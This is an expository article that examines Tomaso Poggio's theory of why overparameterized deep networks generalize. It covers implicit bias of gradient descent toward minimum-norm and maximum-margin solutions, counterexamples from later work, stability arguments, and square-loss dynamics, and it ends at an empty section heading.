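# Tomaso Poggio's theory of optimization and generalization in deep networks

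## The puzzle of networks with more weights than data

A deep neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training using examples. These networks are usually overparameterized, meaning that they have more weights than training examples, often many times more. According to textbook statistics, they should therefore predict badly on examples they were not trained on, yet they predict well. Tomaso Poggio, a professor of brain and cognitive sciences at MIT and director of its Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, has worked since 2016 with Andrzej Banburski, Qianli Liao and others to explain why. The group's best-known answer appears in *Complexity control by gradient descent in deep networks* (Poggio, Liao and Banburski, 2020) and *Theoretical issues in deep networks* (Poggio, Banburski and Liao, 2020). Both papers argue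 that gradient descent, the algorithm that sets the weights, keeps the network simple even though the quantity it minimizes has no term that favors simplicity.

### Networks, losses and training

The networks in Poggio's theory consist of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and passes every result through a fixed function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces the output f(x) for the input x. In a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. Image classifiers usually have one output per class and predict the class with the largest output, but Poggio's papers mostly analyze the two-class case.

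A loss measures how bad an output is. The square loss is (f(x) − y)². The exponential loss is e^(−y·f(x)), so a correct output of size 3 has a loss of about 0.05 and a wrong output of the same size has a loss of about 20. Cross-entropy is the usual choice for classification. With two classes it becomes ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), which falls at nearly the same rate as the exponential loss as a correct answer grows more confident. Poggio calls these last two exponential-type losses. Gradient descent computes how the total loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. Engineers use a stochastic version that estimates these changes from a few examples at a time. The theory mostly uses gradient flow, an idealization with infinitely small steps.

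A network's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its expected error is the average error on new examples from the same source, which experimenters estimate with a test set not used in training. The generalization gap is the difference between expected and training error, or between expected and training loss.

### Why classical theory expected overfitting

Ten noisy points are enough to estimate the two coefficients of a straight line. *Deep networks are not too complex*, a post that accompanied the first of the 2020 papers, likens deep learning to fitting those ten points with a polynomial of a thousand coefficients. Such a curve can pass through every point, noise included, and take any values between them, which statisticians call overfitting.

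Learning theory turns the worry into an inequality. Poggio, Banburski and Liao (2019), in *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks*, an August 2019 preprint, give it in a standard form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function f in a class F satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + c₁·R(F) + c₂·√(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

Here L is the expected loss, L̂ the training loss, N the number of training examples, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The last term accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, and it shrinks as N grows. The middle term contains the Rademacher complexity R(F), which measures how well the class can fit random labels. One computes it by tossing a coin to label each training input +1 or −1, finding the function in the class that agrees best with those labels, and averaging that agreement over many rounds. If the functions output only +1 or −1, the complexity is 1 for a class that can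 match any set of labels and about 0 for a class with a single function.

The number of weights is only a rough guide to this quantity. The norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) matters too. Doubling all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network doubles every output and the Rademacher complexity of the class. A limit on the norm therefore lowers the complexity term without removing any weights. The conventional way to impose one is weight decay, an explicit penalty on the size of the weights. Poggio and his co-authors set out to explain why deep networks often predict well without any such penalty.

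The inequality guarantees a small gap when complexity is low, but when complexity is high the gap may be large or small. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a philosophical study of the debate, stress that the classical guarantees cover every possible source of data, so a complex class may still do well on particular sources. The success of overparameterized networks is therefore consistent with the classical guarantees, but they don't explain it.

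### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the puzzle more pressing in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The table gives some of their results without explicit regularization, plus one row with it for comparison.

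| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, with weight decay and random cropping | 1,649,402 | true | 100.0 | 89.05 |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Alexnet | 1,387,786 | true | 100.0 | 76.07 |
| Small Alexnet | 1,387,786 | random | 99.82 | 9.86 |
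| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | true | 100.0 | 50.51 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | random | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The small Inception network has about 33 weights per training image, and it memorized 50,000 random labels perfectly. Its test accuracy was then at the level of guessing. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network matched 95.20% of random labels, although Zhang and colleagues had not retuned the settings.

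Even a two-layer ReLU network can memorize data on this scale. Zhang and colleagues prove that one with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples, each made up of d numbers. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is 102,352 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has.

The experiment rules out the explanation that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture can express. If this effective class were simple, Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, training error would have to stay close to expected error on random labels too, and would therefore be high. Training error was in fact close to zero, so the Rademacher complexity in the inequality is near its maximum of 1 and the bound is uninformative.

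Explicit regularization does not resolve the puzzle either. Removing weight decay and random cropping lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy by about three points. On ImageNet, removing all the explicit regularizers lowered accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%. That is a large drop, but guessing would score 0.1%, so the network kept most of its ability to predict.

Another comparison in the table matters for any theory built on gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent trained both the Inception network and the network with one hidden layer to fit the true labels perfectly without explicit regularization, yet their test accuracies differ by 35 points. Much of that difference must come from the architecture and how well it matches the data. In later work, Poggio tries to explain this through compositional sparsity, the idea that useful functions are built from simpler functions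 of a few variables each.

Poggio and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks of increasing size on CIFAR-10 and found that test error did not rise once the weights outnumbered the training images, at least over the range they tried. Other researchers have found a different pattern, called double descent, in several kinds of model. As the model grows, test error falls, climbs until the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again.

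### What Poggio means by "generalization"

A network is usually said to generalize if it predicts well on new examples, but Poggio often uses the word in a narrower sense. A November 2019 revision of the preprint *Theoretical Issues In Deep Networks* (Poggio, Banburski and Liao, 2019) defines generalization as the convergence of training loss to expected loss as the number of examples goes to infinity.

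A network can generalize in one sense and not in the other. The unregularized Inception network in the table has a training error of zero and a test error of 14.25%, so its gap is 14.25 points. Most people would call that a decent classifier, but it fails the narrower standard. Poggio and colleagues write that classification error on CIFAR-10 "does not show generalization" when weights far outnumber examples. They also report that for networks with normalized weights and random labels, the gap in cross-entropy loss shrinks very slowly towards zero as the training set grows. Those networks generalize in the narrower sense, even though they classify new images no better than chance.

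Noisy labels make the mismatch unavoidable. Suppose the labels are so unreliable that even the best possible classifier would be wrong on 10% of new examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a network with zero training error then has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however much data it trains on. A proof that the gap vanishes cannot apply to such a network, and a good theory of its predictions has to address the expected error directly.

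### Implicit regularization in the smallest case

Linear models show how an algorithm can favour simple solutions without being instructed to. For example, a model with two weights and one training example might have to satisfy w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights do, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2).

The square loss is (w₁ + 2·w₂ − 5)², and its gradient is 2·(w₁ + 2·w₂ − 5) times the vector (1, 2). Gradient descent can therefore only move the weights along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), they move in that direction until the loss reaches zero at (1, 2). This solution has a norm of √5, about 2.24, the smallest of any solution. The weights (5, 0) fit the example just as well, but their norm is 5, and gradient descent from zero never reaches them.

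Adding a weight decay penalty λ·(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss puts the minimum at 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2), which approaches (1, 2) as λ shrinks to zero. Plain gradient descent thus ends at the limit of the weight decay solutions. Poggio and colleagues start from this known fact about linear models and ask whether something similar happens in deep networks.

The same argument applies when there are many training examples. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of those inputs. Zhang and colleagues show that, when the inputs are linearly independent, the only such combination that fits the data exactly is the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent can reach a different solution if the weights do not start at zero. In the small example, it stops at (3, 1), whose norm is about 3.16, if it starts from (2,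 −1), and it does not move at all if it starts from (5, 0).

Zhang and colleagues doubted that a small norm means good predictions. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their minimum-norm solution had a test error of 1.2% and a norm of about 220. After they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the test error halved to 0.6% while the norm rose to 390. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge predictions by the norm alone, but less so for the more modest idea that, once the representation of the images is fixed, the exact fit with the smallest norm is a good choice. Zhang and colleagues themselves point out that exact fits built to predict badly have much larger norms than the minimum.

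### From the memos to a three-step argument

Poggio came to the question from classical learning theory. In 2004, he, Ryan Rifkin, Sayan Mukherjee and Partha Niyogi published conditions, based on stability, under which a learned function predicts well. Stability is roughly how little the function changes when one training example is removed. Zhang and colleagues discuss this work and say that such notions of stability had proved hard to use. Poggio also taught statistical learning theory, and MIT slides from 2018 list him among the lecturers and Banburski among the assistants.

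The work on deep networks first appeared as a series of memos. "Theory I" (2016) dealt with which functions deep networks can represent efficiently, and "Theory II" (2017) with the shape of the training loss. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) addressed what its subtitle calls the "non-overfitting puzzle", and Banburski and colleagues (2019), in *Theory III*, returned to the puzzle by studying the dynamics of training. Not all of the results lasted, and a footnote in the August preprint of *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (Poggio, Banburski and Liao, 2019) describes that paper as a guide to the "main surviving results" of five earlier memos.

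The strength of the claim also varied. The August preprint "offers a solution to the puzzle". Three months later, the revision called bounds on the classification error an open problem and described implicit regularization as a likely prerequisite for good performance. The *Nature Communications* paper of February 2020 claims in its abstract to solve the puzzle, but its discussion says only that minimum norm "suggests minimum expected error". The abstract of the *PNAS* paper, later in 2020, concludes that gradient descent in deep networks minimizes the expected error. A link through stability supports this stronger wording, and Poggio set it out as a framework in *Stable Foundations for Learning* (July 2020).

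Put together, the argument has three premises:

1. Training an overparameterized network reaches zero training error.
2. Among all the weights that do so, gradient descent selects minimum-norm ones. Under exponential-type losses the weights grow without limit, so the claim is about their directions, meaning each layer's weights divided by their norm.
3. Minimum-norm solutions have low expected error.

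The first premise is largely an assumption in the 2020 papers, and Zhang's experiments support it for networks of the usual kind. The second is a mathematical claim about gradient descent, and most of the group's own work went into it. The explanation depends mainly on the third, and the experiments with random labels limit what it can mean. A network trained on random labels also reaches zero training error and, if the second premise is right, a minimum-norm solution, yet it gets about 90% of new images wrong. So minimum norm alone cannot guarantee low expected error on every dataset. At most it picks out the best of the available fits, or it helps when the norm is small enough, and in either case the data have to contain something that a small-norm network can capture.

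## How gradient descent chooses among weights that fit the data

Poggio and his co-authors offer a conjecture about why training reaches zero error and a derivation of why gradient descent then tends toward minimum-norm weights. Other theorists have since made most of the derivation rigorous, but they have also found networks for which its conclusion is false.

### Reaching zero training error

ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to a unit's input) are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number a multiplies the output by a, since ReLU(a·z) = a·ReLU(z). Suppose such a network classifies every training example correctly, so that every y·f(x) is positive. Scaling up any layer's weights then raises every y·f(x) and lowers the exponential loss, so no finite weights that fit the data can be a minimum. The loss approaches zero only as the norm of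 the weights goes to infinity, where the loss surface flattens and all second derivatives tend to zero. *Theory III* derives both facts. It argues more loosely that the loss curves in at least one direction at the other stationary points, where the network still gets some examples wrong.

Poggio's group uses this contrast to explain why training finds the global minima. Stochastic gradient descent takes noisy steps, and the group compares it to a particle under random kicks, which physicists describe with the Langevin equation. In the long run, the probability of finding such a particle at weights W follows the Boltzmann distribution,

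p(W) = e^(−L(W)/T) / Z

where L is the training loss, T the strength of the noise, and Z the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Points of equal loss are equally likely, so a wide, flat basin collects more probability than a narrow one of the same depth. In high dimensions the difference becomes enormous. A basin 10% wider in each of 1,000 directions has about 10⁴¹ times the volume.

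In their August 2019 preprint, Poggio and colleagues label as a conjecture their conclusion that stochastic gradient descent lands in the flat global minima with high probability. The Boltzmann formula applies to a modified algorithm, stochastic gradient descent with added white noise (independent random changes of equal strength in all directions). To connect it with the ordinary algorithm, they rely on a resemblance between the two and on a simulation with two weights, in which both algorithms were more likely to end up in the flat minimum. With the exponential loss, the Boltzmann distribution also does not exist unless something bounds the weights, because e^(−L/T) tends to 1 as the weights grow along any direction that fits the data, which makes Z infinite.

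Zhang's experiments provide better support, as does a proof by Simon Du and others, cited in *Theory III*, that gradient descent from random weights can reach zero training loss in very wide networks. The rest of Poggio's derivation assumes zero training error.

Flatness also can't explain which fit gradient descent selects. Along every direction that fits the data, the loss approaches zero and the landscape flattens as the weights grow to infinity. The selection must therefore depend on the path the weights take.

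### Separating length from direction

To follow that path, write the weights of layer k as W_k = ρ_k·V_k, where ρ_k is their norm and V_k their direction, treated as one long vector of norm 1. Homogeneity gives

f(W; x) = ρ·f(V; x), with ρ = ρ₁·ρ₂·…·ρ_K

for a network of K layers. Since ρ is positive, the predicted class depends only on the directions.

Under gradient flow, W_k moves with velocity g_k = −∂L/∂W_k. The part of g_k that points along V_k changes the length, and the rest changes the direction. The matrix S_k = I − V_k·V_kᵀ, called a projector, removes the part along V_k. If V_k is (1, 0), for example, it turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). The chain rule then gives

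dρ_k/dt = V_kᵀ·g_k

dV_k/dt = S_k·g_k / ρ_k

The division by ρ_k is there because a sideways push turns a long vector less than a short one. Now let m_n = y_n·f(V; x_n) be the margin of example n on the normalized network. For the exponential loss, the two flows become

dρ_k/dt = (ρ/ρ_k) · Σ e^(−ρ·m_n) · m_n

dV_k/dt = (ρ/ρ_k²) · Σ e^(−ρ·m_n) · (∂m_n/∂V_k − V_k·m_n)

Once the network fits the data, every m_n is positive, so the norms grow forever, but more and more slowly. The square of ρ_k grows at the same rate in every layer, because its derivative, 2·ρ_k·dρ_k/dt, does not depend on k. The exponentials also give most of the influence to the examples with the smallest margins. At ρ = 20, an example with margin 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with margin 1.5. As ρ grows, the directions come to depend almost entirely on the examples closest to being misclassified, called support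 vectors.

Poggio and colleagues compare this with weight normalization, an existing technique that trains length and direction as separate variables. For a single layer, weight normalization gives dV/dt = ρ·S·g, while ordinary gradient flow gives S·g/ρ. The speeds differ by a factor of ρ², but both are zero at the same directions. Weight normalization explicitly holds V at norm 1, and Poggio's group concludes that ordinary gradient descent imposes the same constraint implicitly. The match holds only for the usual Euclidean norm. In their November 2019 revision, Poggio and colleagues also point out that the two methods may reach different minima from the same starting weights. The group later extended the use of length and direction variables from the exponential loss to the square loss in *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss*.

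### Why a large margin means a small norm

The margin of the whole network is its smallest m_n. If a direction V has margin m, the network with norm ρ has y·f(x) = ρ·m on its worst example. For y·f(x) to be at least 1 on every example, ρ must be at least 1/m, so the direction with the largest margin meets this requirement with the smallest weights. In a deep network, ρ is the product of the layer norms. For a given ρ, the sum of the squared layer norms is smallest when all K layers have equal norm. At ρ = 1/m, that sum is K·(1/m)^(2/K), which also falls as m rises.

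When the norm is large enough, a direction with a larger margin has a lower loss. With N training examples, the exponential loss at norm ρ and margin m lies between e^(−ρ·m) and N·e^(−ρ·m), so a direction whose margin is larger by Δ has the lower loss once ρ exceeds ln(N)/Δ. For 50,000 examples and Δ = 0.1, this threshold is about 108. *Theory III* adapts a theorem by Rosset, Zhu and Hastie to show that the direction with the lowest loss at each ρ tends to a maximum-margin direction as ρ goes to infinity. But gradient flow may never reach the lowest loss available at each norm, because it follows the local slope.

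### A two-point example

A linear model with two training points shows the whole process. After multiplying each input by its label, let the points be (1, 0) and (0, 2). The exponential loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−2·w₂), and gradient flow obeys dw₁/dt = e^(−w₁) and dw₂/dt = 2·e^(−2·w₂). Starting from zero, the solution is

w₁ = ln(1 + t), w₂ = ½·ln(1 + 4t)

| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | w₂/w₁ | Margin of the direction |
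|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.40 | 1.86 | 0.77 | 0.791 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 4.15 | 0.60 | 0.857 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 7.60 | 0.55 | 0.876 |
| limit | infinite | infinite | 0.50 | 0.894 |

A direction (v₁, v₂) has margin v₁ on one point and 2·v₂ on the other. The smaller margin is largest when the two are equal, which happens at (2, 1)/√5, where both are 2/√5, or 0.894. The smallest weights that give both points an output of at least 1 are (1, 0.5), which point the same way and have norm 1/0.894. Gradient flow moves the weights toward this direction even though the loss has no explicit term for the norm or the margin.

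The ratio approaches 0.5 very slowly. It exceeds 0.5 by about 0.69/ln(t), so it would not reach 0.51 until t is around 10³⁰, whereas the loss is already down to about 0.00000125 by t = 1,000,000. Poggio and colleagues derive the same 1/log t rate for linear models with one support vector, and a rate of t^(−½·log t) for weight normalization. Ignoring constants, these rates give 0.07 and less than 10⁻⁴¹ at t = 1,000,000.

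Unlike under the square loss, the starting point doesn't affect the limiting ratio of the weights. If they start at (a, b), they become ln(e^a + t) and ½·ln(e^(2b) + 4t), and their ratio still tends to 0.5.

The hidden constraint of unit norm restricts nothing by itself, because any nonzero weights have a unit-norm direction, including those of a network trained on random labels. In the example, every direction with two positive components has norm 1 and classifies both points correctly. *Complexity control by gradient descent in deep networks* overstates the constraint's role in stating that "complexity control is implicit in defining the normalized weights" as the variables of interest. The stationarity condition, dV/dt = 0, selects the direction. For a linear model, it requires the limiting direction to be a positive combination of the support vectors. Here the combination is 4·(1, 0)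 + 1·(0, 2) = (4, 2), which points along (2, 1).

### From linear models to deep networks

The linear result came from Nathan Srebro and his collaborators, as Poggio's group acknowledges. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin direction whenever a linear model can fit the labels. *Theory III* extends the reasoning to deep networks, but its proof that the margin increases assumes that a single support vector eventually dominates the sum of exponentials. *Theory III* acknowledges that this may never happen in a finite run. It never happens in the two-point example, because the first point's loss stays between one and four times the second's.

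Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, found a way around this. They replace the margin with a smoothed version,

ln(1/L) / ‖W‖^K

where ‖W‖ is the norm of all the weights together. This involves every example, and it differs from the true margin (scaled in the same way) by at most ln(N)/‖W‖^K, which vanishes as the weights grow. Lyu and Li prove that once the total exponential loss is below 1, the smoothed margin never decreases, and that it increases whenever the direction of the weights changes. In the two-point example it rises from 0.71 at t = 10 to 0.86 at t = 1,000,000. They also prove that ‖W‖ grows like (log t)^(1/K), so depth makes the growth of the norm even slower.

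In Lyu and Li's experiments on MNIST, the normalized margin of convolutional networks kept rising long after the networks fitted the data. It reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes at a constant step size, and about 0.0012 when they increased the step size as the loss fell. Networks with bias terms behaved similarly, although the theorem doesn't cover them. The proof also requires infinitely small steps for ReLU networks.

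Lyu and Li prove a weaker result about the limit than their title suggests. They show that the limiting directions satisfy the first-order conditions for the minimum-norm problem, known as the KKT conditions. This means that no small change in the weights lowers the norm to first order while keeping every example at the required output. Meeting these conditions guarantees the maximum margin in a linear model, but is only necessary for it in a deep network. Lyu and Li say that it is easy to construct examples in which gradient descent does not reach the global maximum.

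They also left open whether the direction converges, and gave an example of a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, rule this out for networks built from the usual homogeneous layers, including ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers. They show that after the network fits the data, the normalized weights trace a path of finite length, so they converge. The theorem holds for networks of any width but excludes biases and skip connections. In a test on CIFAR, however, the margins of a standard DenseNet, which has both, also stabilized.

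Poggio's group identified the mechanism early, but others gave the general proofs, so credit for the deep case is shared. *Theory III* notes that Lyu and Li's paper and a related one by Nacson and colleagues appeared "well after previous versions of this work". Lyu and Li in turn credit Banburski and colleagues with mathematical insights into the bias towards large margins and with a similar split of the flow into length and direction.

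### When the limit does not maximize the margin

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows that a limit satisfying the first-order conditions need not maximize the margin, even among nearby weights. Its simplest ReLU counterexample has two hidden units and two training points, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. Initially, one unit is active on both points and has a positive output weight, while the other is active on neither. A ReLU that outputs zero for every training example receives no gradient, so the inactive unit never changes. The active unit fits both points alone, and its weights grow until the other unit's are negligible by comparison.

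The active unit ends up pointing along (0, 1), almost at right angles to both inputs, so it needs large weights. To give both points an output of 1, each layer needs a norm of 2, which makes the margin ¼. If each unit fit one point instead, the margin would be about 0.52, so gradient flow reaches less than half of the best margin. Vardi and colleagues make the gap in norm as large as they like by moving the two points closer to opposite directions.

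The result isn't even a local maximum, because switching on the idle unit slightly would improve it. This improvement doesn't appear in the first-order conditions because the idle unit contributes the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, and when both are zero, a small change in each changes the product only to second order.

How much this counts against Poggio's claim depends partly on how often the bad start occurs. Vardi and colleagues prove that standard random initialization produces it with some fixed probability. For these two points and weights drawn from a symmetric Gaussian, the probability is about 0.6%. A wide network is much less likely to begin with all but one of its units inactive. Most of their other counterexamples start from specially chosen weights, and they don't estimate how often random weights would lead to the same failure. They also prove positive results.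 The table lists the main cases.

| Network | What the limiting direction must be |
|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected, any depth | Global maximum of the margin |
| ReLU, fully connected, two layers | Stationary point, perhaps not even a local maximum |
| ReLU, two layers, no shared weights, nonzero input to every hidden unit on every training example | Local maximum, perhaps not global |
| Convolutional, two layers, same condition on inputs | Stationary point, perhaps not even a local maximum |
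| Diagonal (each hidden unit has one input), three or more layers, same condition on inputs | Stationary point, perhaps not even a local maximum |

Poggio's experiments use convolutional networks, for which there is no general guarantee that gradient flow finds even a local maximum of the margin.

Some of the group's statements are therefore too strong. The *Nature Communications* paper describes each possible limit as a margin maximizer, and the abstract of the *PNAS* paper by Poggio and colleagues equates the stationary points with "minimum norm infima of the loss". For deep ReLU networks in general, the proofs establish only convergence to a stationary point of the minimum-norm problem. This still restricts the weights in a way that no term in the loss does, but many directions can satisfy the restriction.

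Poggio and colleagues accept that the limit is not unique. They write in the *Nature Communications* paper that the solution depends on the trajectory of gradient flow and that different solutions will in general perform differently on test data. They consider finding the conditions that lead to the best solution an important open problem. In their own experiments, they trained three-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. All the networks reached zero training error, but their test errors differed.

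## Whether a small norm explains good predictions

The third premise of Poggio's argument is that minimum-norm solutions have low expected error. His group supports it with a stability theorem for linear models and kernel machines, and with experiments on small image classifiers.

### From small norm to stability

Suppose someone trains a model f on n examples, then removes example zᵢ and trains again to get f₋ᵢ. Leave-one-out stability compares the losses ℓ of the two models at the removed example. A learning method has stability β if, on average over training sets,

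E[ℓ(f₋ᵢ, zᵢ) − ℓ(f, zᵢ)] ≤ β

A small β means the model predicts an example left out of training almost as well as one it trained on. Poggio argues that minimum norm gives the best stability, and that the best stability gives low expected error.

For models that fit their training data exactly, stability and expected error are nearly the same thing. The model f₋ᵢ is trained without zᵢ, so its average loss on zᵢ is its expected loss, and ℓ(f, zᵢ) is zero. The left side is therefore the expected loss of a model trained on n − 1 examples. So the theory explains good predictions only to the extent that it shows why a small norm leads to stability.

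In *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution*, Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020) prove a version of that step for linear regression and kernel machines under the square loss. A kernel machine computes a weighted sum of fixed features of the input, and training adjusts only the weights. The proof bounds the difference in loss by the product of two factors, one that grows with the norms of f and f₋ᵢ and one that is the distance between them. The bounds on both factors are smallest for minimum-norm solutions. Intuitively, the data leave some components of the weights undetermined, and these could change arbitrarily when an example is removed, but the minimum-norm solution sets them to zero.

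The theorem shows that the minimum-norm solution minimizes an upper bound on stability. This does not justify Rangamani and colleagues' conclusion that the solution has the best test error of all exact fits. In the earlier example with w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5, suppose the true rule is y = 5·x₁. The weights (5, 0) then predict every new example perfectly, but the minimum-norm weights (1, 2) do not.

The minimum-norm solution can predict poorly even when it predicts better than other exact fits. Rangamani and colleagues simulated a linear rule with 1,000 weights and 200 noiseless training examples. When they added random components to the minimum-norm solution without changing its fit to the training data, test error rose with the size of the addition. For inputs like theirs (independent standard Gaussians), the expected squared error is the squared distance between the learned and true weights. The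 minimum-norm solution recovers only the part of the true weights that lies in the 200 dimensions spanned by the training inputs, which is on average a fifth of their squared length. Its expected error is therefore about 80% of that of a model that always outputs zero.

The bound is also the same for true and random labels on the same inputs, because it depends on the labels only through the length of the label vector, which is √n for any n labels of ±1. With random labels, no model has an expected square loss below 1, the loss from always outputting zero. The bound must therefore be at least 1 for both kinds of labels. So although it can rank exact fits to one dataset, it can't show that any of them predicts well.

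The bound does match experiments in one respect. It grows with the condition number of the kernel matrix, a table of similarities between training inputs. The condition number is the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. For random data, it peaks when the number of examples equals the dimension of the inputs, which is also where test error peaks in double descent.

### The missing step for deep networks

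The proof relies on a property of linear models. Subtracting one kernel machine from another gives a third, whose norm limits how much the predictions of the first two can differ. Subtracting the weights of two deep networks does not give a network with this property. A deep network can also have several minimum-norm solutions, so removing one training example might lead gradient descent to a quite different one.

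Poggio and colleagues do not address this difficulty in the *PNAS* abstract. They cite the link between minimum norm and stability "for overparameterized models" to support their claim about expected error, a question they had left open in the November 2019 draft. The theorem by Rangamani and colleagues, which appeared in June 2020, does not cover deep networks. Poggio and Banburski were more careful in *An Overview of Some Issues in the Theory of Deep Networks* (October 2020), where they presented stability as a new approach to estimating bounds on the expected error.

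In *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers*, Poggio and Liao (2021) say they have proved the deep version of the stability claim, which they describe as a conjecture from Poggio's 2020 memo. But they derive only an upper bound on expected error that increases with the norm. A smaller norm reduces this bound, but that doesn't guarantee a lower error or better stability, so the conjecture remains open on this evidence.

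### Training and test loss on CIFAR-10

The main experimental support is older than the stability argument. In *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (2018), Liao, Miranda and colleagues asked why networks that all fit the training data perform differently on new images. They trained three-layer convolutional networks with 154,464 weights on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. To get a wider range of test results, they pretrained some networks on partly corrupted labels and varied the size of the initial weights in others. The training losses predicted the test losses poorly.

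Liao and colleagues then divided each layer's weights by their norm and measured the cross-entropy again. Test loss now rose almost linearly with training loss, with fitted slopes between 0.81 and 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and about 1.01 on MNIST. The November 2019 draft plots similar data beside a line of slope 1 and presents them as evidence that normalized networks generalize.

Normalization partly explains the small gap between training and test loss. On MNIST, normalization shrank the average output for the most likely class from 60.6 to 0.027. If all ten outputs lie within 0.027 of zero, the cross-entropy lies within 0.054 of ln 10 (2.303), the loss from guessing, whatever the labels are. Liao and colleagues note that all their normalized losses are close to this value. For such small outputs, the loss is roughly ln 10 minus the average amount by which the correct output exceeds the mean output.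 A slope near 1 therefore means that this average margin rises and falls together on training and test images.

A control network trained on random labels is also close to the line, although its test error is at chance. The loss itself is more informative than the gap, because it is near ln 10 for random labels and lower for true ones.

Some of the fits are also weaker evidence than their R² values suggest. The line with slope 0.96 has an R² of 0.9999, but Liao and colleagues fitted it only to networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones, and two tight clusters will always give a nearly perfect line. Networks with true labels and no corrupted pretraining, which are a fairer test, gave a slope of 0.81 and an R² of 0.966. This suggests that the normalized training loss carries information about test loss. Test error roughly followed the normalized loss, though Liao and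 colleagues say they cannot prove that a lower loss means fewer errors.

In the November 2019 draft, the test error of the five-layer networks did not rise as the number of weights passed 50,000. This is weaker evidence because the plot does not show norms or margins, so any theory that predicts good performance from large networks would fit it equally well.

### The square loss and weight decay

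The group changed its mind about the square loss twice. In a November 2019 draft, they expected the weights to converge to minimum-norm solutions, by analogy with linear models. In February 2020, Poggio and colleagues conjectured the opposite for networks with more than two layers, because they could not find a mechanism as robust as the one for exponential-type losses. Experiments by Like Hui and Mikhail Belkin then showed that networks trained with the square loss classify about as well as those trained with cross-entropy, which a theory limited to exponential-type losses cannot explain. In January 2021, Poggio and Liao argued that networks trained with the square loss reach minimum-norm solutions when training combines normalization with weight decay.

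The model fixes the norm of every layer except the last at 1, so a single number ρ sets the scale of the output. Weight decay adds λρ² to the loss. Fitting labels of ±1 exactly requires ρ·m_n = 1 for every example n, where m_n is the example's margin on the normalized network. Every margin then equals 1/ρ, so the exact fit with the smallest ρ has the largest margin.

Mengjia Xu, Akshay Rangamani and Tomer Galanti joined Poggio and Liao to develop the model in *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* (2023). At equilibrium,

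ρ = μ / (M + λ)

where μ is the average margin and M the average squared margin. If ρ starts small, it grows until it is just large enough for some set of directions to fit the data, which gives a fit with a large margin. If it starts large, many directions fit, because the last layer can usually do the job alone. Without weight decay, training may then stop at a nearby fit with a small margin. Weight decay keeps pulling ρ down along the valley of nearly perfect fits.

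Experiments on two CIFAR-10 classes broadly agreed with the theory. Poggio and Liao found that the results depended strongly on the initial weights unless training used both batch normalization (which standardizes the outputs of each layer) and weight decay. The numerical agreement was weaker. The largest margins in the 2023 experiments were about 0.002, so fitting the labels exactly requires a ρ of about 500. With equal margins of that size, the equation puts the outputs within 1% of the labels only if λ is below about 0.00000004. The experiments used λ = 0.001. At that value, the equation predicts outputs only 0.4% as large as the labels. Unless the code scaled the penalty differently, the equation describes those runs only qualitatively.

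The conclusion is also weaker in the 2023 paper, because weight decay biases training toward small ρ but does not guarantee the minimum, and the analysis assumes that training converges and avoids poor local minima. More importantly for the original puzzle, weight decay is an explicit penalty, so the account has to rely on small initial weights for networks trained without one.

The same paper gives a bound on classification error for exact fits, which the 2019 draft lacked. Its main term is 2(ρ + 1)·R, where R is the Rademacher complexity of the normalized networks. With ρ = 500 and 10,000 examples, even an R of 0.01 makes this term about 10, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. In the paper's six-layer experiment, sharper bounds for convolutional networks were still about ten times too large.

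### Low-rank weights and neural collapse

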